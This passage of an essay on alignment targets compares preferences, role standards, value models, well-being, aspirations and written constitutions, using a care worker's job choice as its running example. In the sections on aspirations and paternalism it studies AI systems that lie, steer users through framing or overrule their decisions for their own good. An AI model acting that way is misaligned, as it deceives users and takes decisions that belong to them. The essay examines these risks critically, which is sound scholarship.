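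Gabriel has also worked on contractualism, the view that we should follow rules that people with different interests could agree on. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which he co-wrote, proposes that AI systems approximate such agreements with limited time and computing power. In a later comment, *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation.

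A simulated agreement has much the same weakness as a simulated adviser, because the people concerned haven't agreed to anything. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted real discussion with those affected, and cites evidence that language models still simulate deliberation poorly on disputed ethical questions.

Writing down principles doesn't make them legitimate either. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that when people reasonably disagree, constitutional AI can't justify a controversial answer any better than RLHF or crowdsourcing can. Even principles that everyone accepts can conflict. Razeghi (2026) points to findings in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that in a substantial share of preference data, the stated principles either conflict or don't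 favour one answer. The care worker's assistant may have to correct her mistakes and respect her decision, but neither principle settles whether it should mention the salary a second time. LaCroix (2026) explains in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system can still go wrong because its developers specified the objective badly or because nobody can check what it is doing.

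### Which objections are about preferences themselves?

Several of Gabriel's objections apply only to unfiltered preferences. If someone chooses badly because she has the wrong facts, we can give her the right ones. Inferring what people want is hard, especially in an emergency, but a system can often ask them. Serving their interests instead would require much the same knowledge. Preferences that people have adapted to their circumstances are harder to correct. Information may help someone who doesn't know what she is missing, but Jayamma already knew that the men at the kiln could move on to better jobs, so it might not have changed what she wanted.

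Malicious preferences are a more basic problem. Even full information might not remove a wish to hurt someone, so satisfying preferences can't be a system's only aim. Harsanyi, who based his theory on preferences, excluded malicious ones on moral grounds for this reason. But a system with a rule against harming others can still follow people's preferences in everything the rule allows, which is nearly everything for most requests to an assistant.

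Hume's point has less force when a person's aims affect only himself. If the grass counter is wasting his life, informed preferences are a poor definition of what is good for him. But he may be wrong about his own good and still have the right to decide how to live, as Arneson recognised, so an assistant need not refuse to find him another lawn. The case for overriding him is stronger if he is about to do himself serious and permanent harm. In that case, Gabriel is right that a system needs some standard besides the user's wishes.

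*Justice After Identity* (2026) describes human preferences as evidence relevant to alignment but not its final standard. That is right about what is good for people, but it leaves out the authority people have over their own lives. Yudkowsky thought that when one person is helping another, and the person being helped has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He made an exception for parents and children, and thought that AI would need different precautions. But the rule suits an assistant that helps with rotas and letters. If it predicts that the care worker would apply for the post if she knew the salary, it has a good reason to tell her the salary. If she still says no, it should go back to her rota, even if it predicts that she would say yes if she were better informed.

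## Is there something better than preferences to align AI with?

A rule against harming others can deal with malicious preferences, but it doesn't help an assistant decide what to do for a user whose preferences change with how a question is worded, have adapted to bad circumstances or are based on a mistake. Several recent proposals would have AI systems follow something other than preferences. Their supporters have to explain where this alternative comes from and how a developer could tell whether a system was following it.

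### Doing the job well

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with the standards of the role it fills. For example, we judge a translator by whether the translation is faithful, even if the client would enjoy a more flattering version. Similarly, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road even when its passenger is late.

For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. Such an assistant doesn't assume that someone wants the same things in every setting. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values change but doesn't manipulate them, and it may refuse to help her harm other people. With the care worker, it would mention the salary, show her both descriptions of the senior post, and leave the decision to her. It would still have to learn her preferences, but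 as information it needs to do the job.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that RLHF already works this way in practice, since raters apply standards such as harmlessness and a model can learn those standards from their comparisons. The data and the training can stay the same whether the target is the raters' preferences or the standards, but the choice of target matters when raters are wrong. Suppose most of them fail to notice that an answer demeans a group of people. A model that gives such answers is still aligned with the raters' preferences. But if the target is harmlessness, the raters have made a mistake, and the developer should ask people who are more likely to notice, such as members of the group.

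Like Gabriel, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people a system affects to agree on its standards. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but a fair agreement might give the copyright holders a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on rules for one kind of system more easily than on a single scale for comparing everybody's preferences. When a disagreement affects nobody else, each side can run its own system.

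People still bring their preferences to the negotiation. Care workers who have learned to expect little might accept an assistant that never mentions promotion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour standards that nobody could reasonably reject, which would let someone object on the workers' behalf, but somebody has to judge what is reasonable. They also want an assistant to allow only acceptable changes in a person's values, but they don't give a test for which changes are acceptable.

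### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

The same paper models how people get from values to choices. In this model, people first evaluate their options by each value separately. They then commensurate the values (weigh them against each other as far as they can) and finally decide.

Suppose the care worker scores three jobs out of 10:

| | Pay | Time with residents | Leading a team |
|---|---|---|---|
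| Present job | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Senior post | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Night shifts elsewhere | 3 | 4 | 2 |

When the assistant describes the senior post as handing over her residents, she gives the three values weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Her present job then scores 0.8 + 5.4 + 0.6 = 6.8, and the senior post scores 1.4 + 2.4 + 1.6 = 5.4. When the assistant describes the senior post as leading a team, her weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Her present job then scores 5.0 and the senior post 6.6, so her answer changes.

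A system that recorded only her answers would find a contradiction. This model shows that she rates the jobs the same way each time but weighs the values differently. It also separates the change in weights from her false belief about the pay. If she thinks the senior post pays no more than her present job, she gives it 4 for pay instead of 7, which lowers its total by 0.6 under either set of weights. Correcting the mistake doesn't change either answer, so the assistant would learn it needs to ask about the weights. It can rule out the night shifts without asking, because her present job is better on all three values.

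A weighted sum is only the simplest way to combine values. Someone might instead put one value ahead of all the others, or insist on a minimum of each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow for cases where people can't weigh their values against each other at all, such as a choice between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom.

This detail makes the model harder to fit, because if many reward functions explain the same choices, even more combinations of scores and weights will. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that choices alone may reveal too little, and suggest starting from what language models have learned about the meaning of words such as "helpful". We also can't use the model to determine whether adaptation needs correcting. The care worker may give less weight to leading a team because of years of refusals, or because she has got to know her residents.

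### Telling values apart from other wants

A woman who puts her career ahead of her relationships might be ambitious, or she might be giving in to family pressure. A ranking of her options would look the same in both cases. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose replacing such rankings with "thick models of value", which have enough structure to distinguish what people value from their impulses, addictions and passing fashions. They call the project "full-stack" because they want institutions as well as AI systems to use these models. At present, they argue, a user's wish for meaningful connection gets translated into daily active users for a platform, and then into quarterly revenue for its investors.

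Edelman and colleagues describe several ways to decide what counts as a value. The one they explain most fully comes from Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, who define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". By this test, wanting money only to buy something else doesn't count, though wanting that other thing might. Another test is whether a value improves on earlier ones. For instance, if honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the other person may explain when each should come first.

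Klingefjord and colleagues turned their definition into a procedure called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Some people who began by wanting the chatbot to cite the Bible said, on reflection, that they cared about whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser. These judgements form a graph, which an algorithm uses to find the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

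That is a good result for such a divisive subject, but it shows that people accepted the procedure, not that the procedure found their values. The interviewer may have led them, and Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that in long conversations with an AI system it becomes hard to tell what people think from what they have merely agreed to. The procedure also didn't include choosing actual answers for the chatbot.

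Moral Graph Elicitation also relies on preferences, since someone who judges one value wiser than another is expressing a preference between them. The procedure requires more thought than a click and records some of people's reasons, so their answers should depend less on wording. But it may not help much if a woman's family has taught her that obedience is wise, since she could sincerely rank obedience above independence in an interview.

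Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### Aiming at well-being directly

Another option is to measure how people's lives go rather than what they want. Edelman and colleagues mention Alex London and Hoda Heidari, who define the benefits of AI assistance in terms of Sen's capabilities. This lets them distinguish trivial help from help that advances someone's life plans. Reminding the care worker to buy milk satisfies a preference, but helping her qualify as a nurse gives her choices she didn't have.

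Developers would also need a reason to pursue this target. Edelman and colleagues suggest intermediaries that bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay an AI company according to how much those users flourish. They would measure flourishing by each user's own values, so the standard is only partly objective, and they list how to measure it as an open problem. A company paid this way might earn the most by attracting users whose lives were about to improve anyway.

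An objective standard is the most direct answer to adaptation. Clean water is good for a village whether or not anyone there has thought to ask for it, and a salary stays the same however an assistant describes the job. But somebody still has to decide how much weight each good gets. The senior post, for example, would give the care worker more money but less time with residents she is fond of. If the system uses her weights, they may change with the wording again. If it uses the developer's, it could conclude that she is making a mistake when she just cares more about her residents than the developer would.

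### Building the AI we say we want

People often say they want an AI model to be accurate, then give higher ratings to one that agrees with them. In the workshop paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) think developers should follow the stated wish and disregard the ratings. They propose that a system should solve the user's problem as competently as it can while remaining factually accurate, honest and lawful. No gain in competence can make up for breaking one of these three constraints, and if every useful answer would break one, the system should refuse. Within these limits, it can adapt to local customs and to reasonable differences in values, such as how much people expect to rely on their families in old age.

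Kazeev and Phan would judge a system by its results where possible. A business plan is good if the business survives, whatever the user thought of the plan. The user's goal determines which result to measure. This approach works well against misinformation, because raters' approval doesn't make a false forecast true.

Kazeev and Phan also worry about adaptation across whole societies. They cite a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common. They regard this behaviour as a rational response to bad institutions, and fear that an AI system that followed local preferences would help preserve those institutions. But people can report that a practice is common and still hate it. They also report that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work was never justifiable,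 which is better evidence about values.

For the same reason, they distrust negotiated standards. If most of the people negotiating accept bribery, a fair procedure may produce a standard that allows it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that those who can't afford the bribes would have reasonable grounds to object.

Judging by results creates a danger that Kazeev and Phan call the paternalism loophole. Patients may be more likely to take a medicine they have too much confidence in, and a runner may train harder if someone exaggerates her chances. A system judged only by results would learn to tell such lies. They therefore make honesty a constraint and do not weigh it against the benefits of lying. They still allow a system to choose its framing and emphasis, as a tactful doctor does. But for the care worker, framing alone can change the answer, so an assistant could steer her towards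 the senior post without saying anything false.

It is also unclear whether aspirations differ in kind from preferences. Someone who would rather have an AI model that corrects her than one that flatters her has a preference about AI models, and probably a well-informed one. Kazeev and Phan reply that their constraints don't depend on anybody's opinion, since we can check a claim against the facts, but they concede that the decision to use such checks comes from a particular tradition. Their constraints also don't answer the care worker's main question. Either job is compatible with accuracy, honesty and the law, so a competent assistant would have to go back to what she wants.

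### Principles in writing

AI companies already train models on written principles. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and say that the document directly shapes what the models do. Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety* quotes the constitution's aim of serving "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". The constitution balances this aim against autonomy, so if someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should generally lean towards letting her decide.

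OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The February 2025 version, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), allows a model to "politely push back" when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests", but leaves the final decision to the user. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a similar balance between users' autonomy and precautions against harm.

Both companies therefore combine several of Gabriel's targets, and both would probably have the assistant point out the care worker's mistake about the salary and then accept her answer. Neither has dropped preferences altogether. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it has changed the Spec substantially since 2024 as it learned more about users' preferences.

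Edelman and colleagues think that plain text gives a model too little guidance. Suppose a model is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas and leave the answers to the student. Each is helpful in some sense. Edelman and colleagues compare adding a principle, such as "be safe", to patching a program without knowing what else the patch will change.

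Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) offers a partial answer, because the company now explains the reasons behind its principles. An explanation of why a model should be helpful can guide it in cases nobody foresaw. Edelman and colleagues also want formal guarantees about how a system will apply its values, which seems too much to ask. Doctors and judges work from written principles without such guarantees, though they have precedents, colleagues and appeals to correct them.

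Written principles also don't remove comparisons from training. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to create training data and to rank responses. Whoever or whatever does the ranking can reintroduce the old problems. An AI judge that is swayed by an assertive tone will be swayed whether it is told to pick the answer it prefers or the one that better serves the user's long-term flourishing.

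### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson avoided many of these objections by defending preferences as evidence of welfare. They argued that people's preferences are good evidence of what benefits them when they are choosing with their own interests in mind, know the relevant facts and are good judges of the matter. They denied that welfare consists in getting what we prefer, so a mistaken preference is misleading evidence about welfare, much as a faulty thermometer gives misleading evidence about a fever.

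On this account, the defects of preferences are reasons to trust some of them less. The care worker's preference for early shifts is strong evidence that they suit her, because she has worked both kinds for years and has only herself to consider. Her preference for her present job is weaker evidence while she is wrong about the pay. If she is staying for the residents' sake, that preference is little evidence of her own welfare, though it may be good evidence of what she values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a similar position when they describe preferences as proxies for values.

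We can often tell when the evidence is good without a theory of welfare. People knew that fever was bad for them long before anybody could explain it, and we can often see that someone is lonely or in pain. Judging is harder in cases like the care worker's choice between money and her residents, where common sense gives no clear answer either. Edelman and colleagues add that even collecting preferences takes some idea of what matters, because nobody can ask about every possible pair of options. An interviewer who wants to know whether someone values integrity has to think of asking whether she would keep a promise under pressure. This is a good objection to the view that preference data is neutral, but Hausman and McPherson's argument doesn't depend on that view.

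Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, argued in 1986 that we can also "launder" preferences before we count them, leaving out those that people hold by mistake or would be ashamed to defend in public. Edelman and colleagues reply that such corrections always borrow a standard from outside the preferences. They are right, but their own models also need a standard for what counts as a value, so the objection applies to both approaches. Laundering at least starts from what the person wants, and whoever does it has to justify each departure from that.

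Fumagalli's defence of preferences against Sugden's opportunities works whether welfare is the satisfaction of preferences or that satisfaction is only a sign of it. Part of the defence is that opportunities are hard to measure, because we have to know how different the options are as well as how many there are. A café with twenty brands of the same tea doesn't offer more than a café with tea, coffee, soup and cake. Fumagalli thinks it is hard to measure how different options are without asking what people prefer. Sen's capabilities are a different kind of measure, but comparing two people's capabilities raises a similar problem.

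### Who gets to overrule whom?

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. A system that follows a user's actual preferences has no reason to do this, but one that aims at her welfare, values or aspirations may have a reason to act against what she wants. Aiming at her informed preferences carries some of the same risk. Harsanyi's principle makes a person's own wants the final test, but a system can still claim to know better than she does what she would want if she were well informed.

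A system that judges better than a person overall can still be wrong in many of the cases where they disagree. Suppose the care worker picks the better of two options 70% of the time, the assistant picks it 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. Only the assistant is right in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of cases, and only the care worker is right in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. So when they disagree, the assistant is right 24 times out of 38, or about 63% of the time, and always overruling her would be a mistake in more than a third of those cases. If she were right 90% of the time, which is plausible for decisions about her own daily life, the assistant would be right in only 31% of their disagreements.

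Even at 63%, the decision is hers, and the assistant can usually give her its reasons instead of overruling her. If she finds them convincing, she gets most of the benefit of its better judgement without losing control.

The risk therefore depends on what a system is allowed to do as well as on what it aims at. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make respect for the user's autonomy part of being a good assistant. Nussbaum's list of capabilities offers some protection too, because it includes control over one's environment. A measure of welfare that included only health and income would not offer that protection.

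Defenders of preferences also point out that people have to choose any replacement, and that they will choose the one they prefer. They are right, but a standard that people choose because they prefer it doesn't have to be about satisfying preferences. A town may vote for a speed limit because most residents prefer one, and the limit then applies to drivers who would rather go faster. The defenders' point does mean that a developer who picks the standard on its own imposes its preferences on everyone who uses the system.

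The table compares the targets, assuming that a system can follow each of them reasonably well.

| Target | Context dependence | Adaptation | Misinformation | Risk of paternalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | Remains | Remains | Remains | Low |
| Informed preferences | Remains where the facts don't settle the choice | Corrected only where it rests on ignorance | Corrected | Moderate, if the system acts on predictions that the user rejects |
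| Preferences as evidence of welfare | Unstable preferences count for less | Suspect preferences count for less | Mistaken preferences count for less | Moderate, depending on what other evidence counts |
| Standards for a social role | The user sees both descriptions, but may still be torn | Depends on who agrees the standards | Corrected, if the role includes telling people their mistakes | Low, if the role includes respecting decisions |
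| Thick models of value | Reduced by asking for reasons | Reduced, but with no settled test for which changes are acceptable | Not corrected directly, since good values can go with false beliefs | Moderate, because someone decides what counts as a value |
| Objective well-being | Avoided, except in weighing its parts | Largely avoided | The user's mistakes matter less, but the system's matter more | High, unless control over one's own life is included |
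| Aspirations, with fixed constraints | Remains, because framing is allowed | Some harmful customs excluded, personal cases left open | Corrected | Moderate, because honesty rules out lies but not steering |
| Written principles | Depends on how people or AI judges apply them | Depends on the principles | Corrected, if they require honesty | Depends on how much weight they give to autonomy |
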